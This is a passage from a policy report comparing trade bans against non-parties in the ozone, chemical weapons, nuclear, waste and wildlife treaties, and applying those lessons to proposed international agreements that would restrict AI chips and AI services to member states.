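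The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022, more than ten years before it could have lost any trade by staying out. Congress had passed a law in 2020 to phase down HFCs, so joining required little further change. As in 1987, American producers faced limits at home and had reason to want the same limits for their competitors.

The Kigali Amendment is an imperfect test of what happens without a ban. Governments and companies plan years ahead, and some governments may have ratified with the 2033 ban in mind. They were also joining an established system, with the Multilateral Fund and three decades of experience in replacing one group of chemicals with another. The countries that had not ratified by late 2025 still have several years before the ban restricts their trade in HFCs.

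## Non-party trade bans in weapons, waste and wildlife treaties

Like the ozone treaty, treaties on weapons, waste and wildlife restrict trade with non-parties, but often these are states with stronger reasons to stay out or enough influence to obtain an exception. A government may stay out of a weapons treaty because it wants the weapon, while the countries that hesitated to join the ozone treaty worried mostly about cost, which richer members could help them cover.

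### Chemicals that can become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, prohibits chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Many chemicals used to make these weapons also have ordinary uses, so the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different trade rules. The rules below come from the treaty text, published by the OPCW, which implements the convention, and from *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar.

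| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Ban |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol for dyeing textiles, a flame retardant called DMMP | Exports with a certificate until April 2000, then a ban on imports and exports |
| 3 | Phosgene for plastics, triethanolamine for cosmetics and cement | Exports with a certificate |

In the certificate, the government of the buying state names the chemicals, the quantities, the final users and the intended uses, and promises that nobody will use the chemicals for weapons or pass them on to another country. The treaty required members to consider after five years whether Schedule 3 needed further measures, but exports with a certificate remain legal.

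Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities, so a trade ban on them would have cost members far more. The convention's bans cover only chemicals that are more dangerous and less widely traded, which also limits what non-members lose. In May 2000 the members exempted some products with low concentrations of Schedule 2 chemicals, and consumer goods in retail packaging. The ozone treaty, by contrast, banned imports of refrigerators and other finished goods.

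### The American debate of 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and none had to come from a country with a large chemical industry. It reached that number in October 1996, before the United States had ratified. American companies then risked losing customers in member states because their own government had not joined.

Two weeks before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, Senator Joseph Biden pointed out at a hearing that the United States itself, under Presidents Reagan and Bush, had insisted on the treaty's sanctions against non-parties (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the senators that America's allies would have to impose those sanctions on the United States if it did not ratify.

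According to the Congressional Record (1997), one senator who supported the treaty said that many in the industry expected to lose $600 million a year. That was 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports, and about 0.16 per cent of the $365 billion in total sales that the Chemical Manufacturers Association reported. The senator did not explain how the industry had arrived at the estimate. The ban itself would have affected few plants, since Biden counted fewer than 35 American facilities under the Schedule 2 rules. The companies also feared for their reputation, and in 1996 the heads of 53 chemical companies had warned that staying out might endanger the industry's position as the world's preferred supplier.

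Opponents mostly argued about other things. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee, said that the association spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. Companies' estimates of their reporting costs ranged from about $1,500 for a small firm to $250,000 for a large one. Other critics warned that inspectors might conduct industrial espionage, or said that the governments most likely to use chemical weapons would stay out or cheat. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a critical paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, conceded that exporters would face stricter limits if the United States stayed out, but treated this as a reason to distrust the industry's support.

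The Senate gave its consent on 24 April, according to a certification published by the Acronym Institute, and the treaty took effect five days later. The vote was 74 to 26. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present, so this one would have failed if eight supporters had switched sides. The day before the vote, Moore (1997) had put the chances at no better than even in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, with 10 or 12 senators undecided. The contest was close enough that even a minor argument could have decided the result.

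However, lost sales do not appear to have been the deciding argument. Moore's list of the reasons undecided senators gave for leaning towards the treaty included the fear of seeming to favour poison gas, but not exports. He opposed the treaty and may have picked the reasons he found easiest to answer. But the association's president, Frederick Webber, did not mention lost sales in his opening statement to the committee either. He called the treaty the right thing to do, and his association had worked on it for close to 20 years. Shortly before the vote, supporters had also agreed to 28 conditions, including one that required search warrants for inspections that a company refused, and Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, had come out in favour of the treaty.

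The trade clause gave a large and well-organised industry a reason to press its own government to ratify. Companies that together stood to lose $600 million could lobby the Senate, testify before it and sign letters. A loss of that size would hardly matter to the United States in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, which treats each country as a single player that weighs its total gains and losses. A small penalty can therefore have more effect than its size suggests if it falls on people with political influence.

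### States that wanted the weapons

The convention now has 193 members. Rautenbach and Kumar credit its trade measures with promoting universal membership but offer no evidence separating the effect of these measures from other reasons to join. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Syria stayed out through 13 years of the Schedule 2 ban and joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Losing access to some flame retardants and dyeing chemicals is a minor inconvenience for a government that considers chemical weapons important to its survival.

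Members still have a reason to keep the ban, because it denies such governments ingredients for weapons. CustomsMobile's *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals*, a copy of the American regulations, shows that companies in the United States may not sell these chemicals to non-parties or buy them from non-parties. The same self-interest made the ozone bans credible. Members would have had much less reason to keep a ban against the United States in 1997, because European governments did not fear that American companies would supply a hostile weapons programme.

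A trade benefit can also attract states that join in bad faith. Under the convention, members must not hinder peaceful trade in chemicals with one another, and several former American defence secretaries argued that a country such as Iran could join to obtain technology and then use it for weapons. Reinsch replied that the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls, would go on refusing sales to suspect buyers in states that had joined the treaty. That reduces the danger, but it also means that joining does not guarantee access to the goods, so members have less to offer states they distrust.

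### Nuclear trade and the exemption for India

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire them. Article III.2 bars members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any state other than these five unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), meant to reveal whether a country diverts material to weapons.

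This was a weak penalty for staying out. A member without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, while a non-party had to accept them only on what it bought and could run a separate weapons programme with its own material. In 1974 India, a non-party, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on common export guidelines by consensus. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own laws.

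In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to make new sales of reactors and fuel only to countries that had put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers were exempt from this condition. A country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a weapons programme could no longer buy from the main suppliers, except under older contracts and in a few special cases.

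India could have escaped the restriction only by joining the treaty and giving up its arsenal, because the treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a weapon before 1967. India refused, tested again in 1998, and went on building reactors of its own design. By 2008 it was short of uranium and running its reactors well below capacity. The restriction had hurt India's power industry but had not brought the country into the treaty.

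On 6 September 2008 the suppliers exempted India, as the United States had urged. In return, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military programme, to open the civilian ones to IAEA safeguards, and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It did not have to join the treaty, give up its weapons or stop making material for more. Russia, France, the United States and several uranium exporters soon signed agreements to trade with it.

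Supporters of the deal could point out that it put 14 of India's 22 reactors under safeguards, more than the restriction had achieved in 16 years. India also had a good record of not passing nuclear technology on to others. But Colombia had already met the ozone treaty's limits on the chemicals when it received its exemption from that treaty's restrictions, whereas India received its exemption while still building nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty exists to prevent.

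The suppliers had their own reasons to give way, since India was a large future market for reactors and the United States wanted it as a partner against China's growing power. Any of the 45 governments in the group could have blocked the decision, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted at first but gave in. A consensus rule can therefore fail to protect a trade restriction when a powerful member wants it lifted.

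Waivers also change what other holdouts expect. Pakistan asked for similar treatment, and China agreed to build two more reactors there. China argued that its older agreements with Pakistan covered the reactors, but other suppliers disputed this. An important country that stays out may conclude that it can wait until suppliers want its trade enough to waive the restriction. A small country has less reason to hope for a waiver, so a restriction that suppliers can waive puts the least pressure on the states whose membership matters most.

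### Waste and wildlife

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls international shipments of hazardous waste, chiefly to stop rich countries from dumping it on poor ones. Article 4 forbids members to export such waste to non-parties or import it from them. Article 11 allows this trade under separate agreements with non-parties, if those agreements protect the environment at least as well as the convention does. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) argues that the convention's secretariat's lack of control over how countries apply these agreements is a weakness.

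The United States uses the exception to trade waste without joining the convention. It signed in 1990, and the Senate consented in 1992, but Congress has never passed the laws needed to carry the convention out. American companies trade waste for recycling with other developed countries under an OECD agreement, and the United States has its own agreements with Canada and Mexico. The ban mainly closes off the waste trade with developing countries. American firms already have much of the trade they would want from membership, so they have little reason to lobby to join, as chemical companies did for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

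CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, does not ban trade with non-parties. Members may accept shipments from a non-party if its authorities issue documents comparable to the permits that members use. Wildlife traders exploited this by passing illegal goods through non-parties to make them look lawful. In 1994 the members decided to accept such documents only from states that had told the CITES secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible for them.

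This approach suits a treaty for which a state's treatment of its wildlife matters more than its membership. A non-party that wants to sell orchids has to set up much the same permit system as a member. If it does so honestly, members gain little by banning trade with it. If nobody checks, however, a state can use the documents to keep trading while it ignores the treaty.

| Treaty | Goods | Rule for non-parties | What can replace membership | Main holdouts |
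|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Schedule 2 chemicals | Ban on imports and exports | Nothing, though some products are exempt | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the suppliers' guidelines | Nuclear material and equipment | No new sales without safeguards on all nuclear activities | Full safeguards, or a waiver like India's | India, Israel, Pakistan |
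| Basel Convention | Hazardous and some other waste | Ban on imports and exports | A separate agreement with equivalent standards | United States |
| CITES | Listed animals and plants | Trade with comparable documents | The documents | A few states, including North Korea |

### What world trade law allows

A state that does not join a treaty keeps its rights under other treaties, and most such states now belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), forbids members to treat one member's goods worse than another's and forbids most outright bans on imports and exports. A ban on trade with non-parties that belong to the WTO would break both rules, so it needs an exception.

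DeSombre's *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy* explains that two of the general exceptions in Article XX matter for the environment. One covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The other covers measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts production or consumption at home. Neither excuses arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail.

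Governments have had trouble meeting this test when they acted alone. In 1991 and 1994, GATT panels ruled against American bans on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, and both suggested that the United States should have tried a multilateral approach. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body also ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles. It accepted the aim but objected that the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. In 2001, after the United States had made a real effort to negotiate with the rest and loosened its demands, the Appellate Body let the ban stand.

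A treaty helps answer these objections. Many governments have agreed on the goal, so the ban looks less like protection for one country's industry. Outsiders have also had the chance to negotiate and join. Exempting non-parties that already comply helps further, because the ban then depends on a state's conduct rather than its membership. Without this exemption, members would find it hard to justify refusing goods from a country that meets every limit in the treaty.

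De Anzizu, who works for an environmental law group that favours treaty bans on trade with non-parties, concludes that trade law permits them if they match the rules for trade among members. Read strictly, that condition would rule out the ozone treaty's ban, since its members could keep trading CFCs with one another for years. No WTO panel has ruled on such a ban, so the legality of these bans is still open to argument.

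The lack of rulings may be partly because, as DeSombre notes, a threat to restrict trade breaks no trade rule until a government carries it out. She proposes treating weak environmental rules as a hidden subsidy, which other countries could offset with a duty. Like a climate border tax, such a duty would only cancel the outsider's cost advantage.

Governments can defend trade bans in weapons treaties under a different exception, Article XXI. It lets a government take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear material, arms or supplies for armed forces, or is taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. For decades governments assumed that each could decide for itself when the exception applied. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022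 other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings have not taken effect.

More recent complaints also concern measures that governments took on their own. In December 2022 China challenged American controls on exports of advanced chips, and in May 2025 Russia challenged the European Union's carbon levy on imports. Even if the WTO cannot enforce a ruling, the law affects how outsiders respond, because a country that believes a ban is illegal can present its own tariffs as a justified reply.

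### The plastics talks

In 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution. Before the second round of talks, in 2023, several proposed restricting trade with non-parties. De Anzizu lists the European Union, Norway, Monaco, Georgia, Ecuador, the Cook Islands and a coalition of countries that wanted a strong treaty. She recommends that if the treaty bans a type of plastic, an additive or a product, members should also stop or restrict trade in it with non-parties. She also suggests that negotiators consider a complete ban on imports from non-parties of all plastic materials, products and waste that the treaty covers.

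The narrower version resembles the ozone treaty's ban on CFCs and would be similarly hard to apply to finished goods, since customs officers cannot see which additives a toy contains. The wider version could affect much ordinary trade. If a few large plastics producers stayed out of the treaty, members might lose as much from this version as non-members, and would then have reason not to enforce it.

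The talks have also shown how hard such a clause can be to adopt. Sessions in Busan in late 2024 and in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a treaty, largely because oil and plastics producers opposed limits on production. The negotiators have worked by consensus, so the countries that a ban would pressure can keep it out of the text.

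## Proposals to reserve AI chips and AI services for treaty members

Unlike the plastics treaty, the AI agreements that researchers have proposed would not need every government's consent. A smaller group of states could start one and restrict trade with the rest. The restrictions would cover AI chips, the processors that advanced AI runs on, and in most proposals also AI services, meaning access to AI models or to rented AI chips over a network. Four such proposals differ widely in what members would have to do and which states would join first.

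### Certificates for countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early and detailed proposal of this kind, modelled partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and leaves enforcement to governments. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. A state that wants its airlines to reach these markets therefore has a strong reason to supervise them properly.

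Under the AI proposal, a new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to license the development of very large AI models, the firms that train them, and the operators of large data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 AI chips. Operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms. The organisation would check the country's laws and its ability to enforce them. The scheme would cover only civilian AI, so a government could still build military systems outside it.

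Certified countries could then stop exporting AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified countries, and refuse to import goods made with AI from those countries. The import rule would keep out, for example, a medical scanner designed with the help of a model trained in an uncertified country, even if the scanner itself contained no AI.

Customs officers would face the same difficulty as with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, since a scanner may bear no trace of the AI that helped design it. Certifying whole countries would make the check somewhat easier, because officials would need to know only where a model was trained, not how its developer tested it. But they would still have to find out which model the manufacturer used. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

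The scheme has no minimum number of members. Each state would adopt the restrictions in its own law, so a few could begin and others could follow. Trager and colleagues suggest that this option might even help negotiations among a larger group, presumably because reluctant governments would know that the rest could go ahead without them.

A non-member qualifies by passing the required laws and showing that it can enforce them. A small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, but its government would remain responsible for penalties. Exporting countries would require certification before selling chips, but could still refuse a sale for other reasons.

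Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger form, in which a country receives its certificate only if its own law contains the trade restrictions. Suppose country A is certified and wants to keep buying AI services from country B, which is not. In the basic scheme, A can decline to ban those imports. In the stronger one, A would lose its certificate for declining, and the other certified countries would have to restrict trade with A as well. This partly solves the problem of members that would rather leave punishment to others. Punishing a free rider normally requires states to act together, but under this scheme it would happen by default unless they acted together to prevent it.

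The stronger form would take more political will to set up, and it might not survive the departure of a major economy. If the United States left, the remaining members would have to cut off American AI products or change the rule, and changing the rule would probably be easier. Trager and colleagues expect that losing a few key markets could reduce the scheme to its basic form, if it survived at all. The automatic penalty is therefore most useful against a small country that wants an exception.

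As evidence that trade penalties work, proponents cite a 2022 review of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, in which agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This supports the general approach, but governments may add such provisions mainly to agreements they already intend to keep.

### Chips in return for oversight

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes arrangements modeled on the nuclear treaties. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards and monitor whether states comply, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

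At home, members would require companies to notify the government before very large training runs, protect their models from theft and share safety test results. Companies might later need regulators' approval before such runs. Members would also track their advanced chips.

The trade restriction is much narrower than the one Trager and colleagues propose. It covers only the most advanced AI chips and the equipment needed to produce them, not goods made with the help of AI. In an earlier paper, Belfield and his co-authors estimated that these chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. These shares understate the value of the trade affected, because AI chips are expensive, but a government could join without policing ordinary electronics.

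Belfield would introduce the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Companies record who is responsible for each chip at every stage, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as a way to verify a chip's location.
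4. Members withhold chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

If members left the ban until last, they would have a way to detect smuggling before outsiders had a new reason to smuggle. The ozone treaty's parties imposed their ban first and introduced licensing only after a black market had developed.

The hardware could also make the ban more effective than any restriction on CFCs. In one design, a chip needs regular digital approval from another party and slows down or stops without it. Belfield suggests using this to disable smuggled chips. Members could presumably also use it against a state that joined, bought a large stock of chips and then left. An exporter of CFCs had no control over a shipment once the buyer had it.

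Few countries supply advanced chips, so the agreement needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They already cooperate on American chip export controls. Belfield thinks they would extend this cooperation because they would not want a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts companies with low taxes. The risk of this leakage would make the threat to restrict trade more credible.

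A non-member can join by making a verifiable commitment and satisfying the agency that it complies. It may then buy chips in large quantities. A state that fails can try again later.

Current American policy gives buyers no such standard to meet. In May 2025 the administration appeared to be planning to repeal the "diffusion rule", which limited chip exports worldwide, and to keep older controls on particular groups of countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the government had staff to handle. It expected either lopsided deals or a backlog that would halt exports by accident. A certificate from an international agency could replace some of this bargaining if exporting governments accepted the agency's judgment.

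Belfield lists several weaknesses in his own plan. A ban encourages smuggling, chipmaking elsewhere and research into AI that needs fewer chips. Like the nuclear treaty, it could seem unfair because it lets only some states have a technology. Large buyers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent it. He also assumes that progress in AI will continue to depend heavily on computing power, and says the plan would be much less compelling if it did not.

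China is the hardest case. Belfield argues that the agreement would be less hostile than the existing controls because it would offer China a way to regain access. But he thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The ban would then work like an ordinary export control and give China no reason to change its rules, unless China could pass the agency's checks without being a member.

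### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such AI could cause human extinction, and they provide a full draft treaty to prevent it.

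Members would ban the largest training runs, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and admit inspectors. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, they would also have to place every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Companies could keep their data centres and keep running existing models, but inspectors would monitor how they used the chips.

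Article VI sets the rules for trade:

| Goods | Sales to members | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved | Normally refused |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips and the machines for making them | Unrestricted | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The rule in the last row covers far more than Belfield's ban. The draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced, which includes smartphone processors. The rule would mostly create paperwork if the coalition routinely approved sales of these chips to outsiders. If it refused many of them, outsiders would lose ordinary electronics and members would lose a large export market.

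The restriction in the second row makes membership less valuable to a country that hopes to build its own chip industry. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a chip factory can produce new ones for much longer. Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, acquire the machines, build factories and then withdraw. Under their proposal, the council would therefore consider the risk of withdrawal before approving a sale, even to a member.

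Non-parties could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet. Scher and colleagues would allow this because inspectors would be monitoring those chips, but they say members could also ban remote rental and even access to AI models. Each ban would put non-parties at a greater disadvantage, but it would also give them more reason to obtain their own chips, which inspectors could not see.

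In a separate post about non-parties, MIRI proposes import bans on AI services developed outside the coalition. Without them, foreign companies that saved money on safety and monitoring could undercut firms in member countries, which would then lobby against joining. The ban could also hurt members, because their own developers would have stopped building more capable models while an outsider with enough chips could continue. MIRI recognises that the outsider's models might become better than any available to members. The ban would then keep businesses in member countries from using the better models.

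MIRI also wants to make membership attractive. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and poorer countries would receive technical help and financial support. The founders would do much of the expensive early monitoring. Under the draft treaty, only members of the Executive Council contribute to the regular budget, so a small country outside the Council could join without paying for the central staff.

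However, such a country would have little influence. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. Each can also veto the technical staff's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any medium-sized training run, wherever it took place. Developing countries had much more say in the ozone treaty's fund.

The draft also gives states a reason to join that is unrelated to trade. If there is credible evidence that any state, whether a member or a non-party, is trying to develop superintelligence, members may impose sanctions, sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, destroy its AI hardware by military force. A country that has agreed to inspections can show that its chips are harmless, and Scher and colleagues count being able to own chips without provoking such a response as a benefit of membership. If many states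 joined under these rules, it would be hard to tell how much the chip ban had contributed.

MIRI's proposal would also make leaving the treaty difficult. A withdrawing state would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could be used to develop superintelligence. It could still face military action afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

Taiwan is a practical problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips but might be unable to sign. If members treated it as a non-party, they would normally have to deny it the machines it uses to make their chips. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan does not belong to that treaty but says it is bound by its principles, and it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

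Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition of the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. They acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, so they outline a gradual route that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### A coalition without the superpowers

Another proposal has middle powers act first. These countries cannot compete with the United States and China in developing AI and have little control over what either does with it. In a summary on the online forum LessWrong, eva b describes an agreement that they could use to pressure both.

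Members would accept limits and inspections, such as those in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. A non-member could presumably have these restrictions lifted by joining and accepting the same inspections.

Further penalties would depend on what an outsider did. The agreement would define a series of red lines for dangerous AI research and attach a response to each. Responses would escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. A country that stayed out but did no dangerous research would therefore lose only its AI trade with members.

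All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so that any retaliation would be spread across the coalition. This would make it harder for the target to blame one government, but the target could still punish the member that was easiest to hurt.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Until then, governments could show that they were willing to join without giving up much or provoking a superpower. The threshold is meant to be high enough to put real pressure on the United States and China and low enough for middle powers to reach without them. As more countries joined, those outside would lose more. Eventually each superpower could seriously harm the other by joining, and the last one outside would be isolated.

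The threshold may be too low to start that process. In the earlier ten-country example, two founders (20 per cent of the countries) can attract a third if outsiders do not retaliate. If outsiders do retaliate, the founders are worse off than with no treaty, and the third country stays out. That example is invented and concerns tariffs on trade in general, but this coalition would start with both superpowers outside and would be trying to stop work that they consider important, so it could hardly assume that they would not retaliate.

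GDP and population are also poor measures of a coalition's power over AI. A group could pass both tests without including any country that makes AI chips or the machines for producing them, and its export ban would then withhold very little. A smaller group with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could withhold much more but still fail the population test. A test like Montreal's might instead use members' share of the world's production or purchases of AI chips.

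The proposal depends on acting early. A superpower that believed it was close to building superintelligence, and that this would give it a permanent advantage, might accept enormous temporary losses, even complete economic isolation.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that relying on American or Chinese AI would leave middle powers' economies and politics exposed to decisions made elsewhere. But it advises them not to sever valuable partnerships, which a ban on AI trade with both superpowers would do.

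### Which states go first

The proposals also differ in how much AI development they would regulate. The usual measure is the number of computing operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Proposal | Founding members | When trade restrictions start | Training runs that members regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Any willing group of states | When each state adopts them in law | Licence above about 10²⁴ operations |
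| Belfield | United States and allies that supply chips | After chip tracking, audits and hardware controls | Notification and safety tests above 10²⁶ |
| Scher and colleagues | United States and China | When the agreement takes effect | Approval above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ |
| Middle-power coalition | Middle powers | At 20% of world GDP and 20% of population | Possibly the same limits as Scher and colleagues |

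Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The scheme of Trager and colleagues would require a developer to have a licence to train a similar model. Belfield's threshold would not cover such a model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training it, because even medium-sized models might become dangerous as training methods improve.

These differences affect how large a trade penalty would have to be. A state that joined Belfield's agreement could go on developing advanced AI under supervision, so the threat of losing chips might be enough to bring it in. A state with ambitious AI companies would give up far more by joining a halt. Scher and colleagues would deny outsiders more goods than Belfield would, but the threat of losing them may not outweigh what such a state would give up by joining. A country with no hope of developing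 advanced AI itself would give up much less, and could gain overall from access to the coalition's computers.

As with the ozone treaty, the founders need a reason to join other than the trade restrictions. Belfield's proposal starts with governments that already restrict chip exports together, mainly out of concern about China. The proposal by Scher and colleagues depends on the two leading AI powers first becoming convinced of the danger. The middle powers would have to believe they could withstand retaliation from both.

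The plans could also conflict. A chip agreement among American allies might make China less willing to lead a coalition with the United States. The middle-power plan would be strongest if it included the same supplier countries that Belfield's plan needs. If the Netherlands joined the middle-power plan while Taiwan and the United States stayed out, the Dutch government would have to restrict sales of chip-making machines to both, and the supply of new AI chips could fall for members as well.

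## What a country would lose if cut off from chips and AI services

All four proposals assume that a country would suffer without the members' AI chips and services. The threat looks strong because few countries can make such chips, but an outsider may be able to smuggle chips, rent them abroad, buy Chinese ones or manage with fewer.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, in only a couple of plants. To make the transistors small enough, a factory needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML builds them. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

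| Step | Main companies | Position | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Over 80% of the market | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Nearly all | Taiwan |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Sole maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Dominate the market | South Korea, United States |

Nvidia's share comes from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, and the other positions come from the MIRI Technical Governance Team. Google is a growing rival to Nvidia. According to *AI chips*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, Google's chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. But Google and Broadcom, which ships the chips, are both American, so this competition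 does not give an outsider another country to buy from.

A refusal at any one step makes it very hard for a newcomer to build its own supply chain. It does not stop existing factories, so if Taiwan stayed outside a chip agreement, its plants could keep making processors for anyone with a design.

Chips are also scarce, so members lose less by refusing a sale. The American think tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can build data centres, and that new factories take years to build. While the shortage lasts, another customer will probably buy any chip that members withhold from an outsider. Members would lose more if supply caught up with demand.

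### How the loss grows

If a country outside the treaty were cut off, its data centres would normally run as before at first, but it would fall behind as others kept buying chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, the share held by a country that owned 5 per cent of it and could buy no more would fall to 2 per cent after one year, 0.8 per cent after two and 0.3 per cent after three.

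Some of its chips will also fail. If it starts with 100,000 and a tenth fail each year, it will have about 73,000 left after three years. To keep its original share, it would need the equivalent of nearly 1.6 million.

Old chips use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, Blackwell, according to an Epoch AI study of China's chip industry. A data centre with a fixed power supply could therefore do over five times as much work with the newer chips. The gap may widen even faster for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

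A government that looks only one year ahead may therefore see little reason to join, even if the loss would be severe after five years. It can also delay the loss by stockpiling. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before American limits on it took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, after less than two years.

These calculations assume that treaty members keep adding chips. Under the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, members might buy far fewer new chips, and a country outside the treaty would then fall behind more slowly as its own chips age.

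### Smuggling and resale

China is the best test of what a large country can replace, because the United States has withheld its most advanced chips since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, estimates the computing power available to China from each source, measured in H100s:

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
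|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's computing power. ChinaTalk separately estimated nearly the same number, based on how much computing power Chinese AI models need. The legal imports include many weaker chips that Nvidia designed to stay within American limits. A treaty could cut off this supply by banning exports of all AI chips to non-parties.

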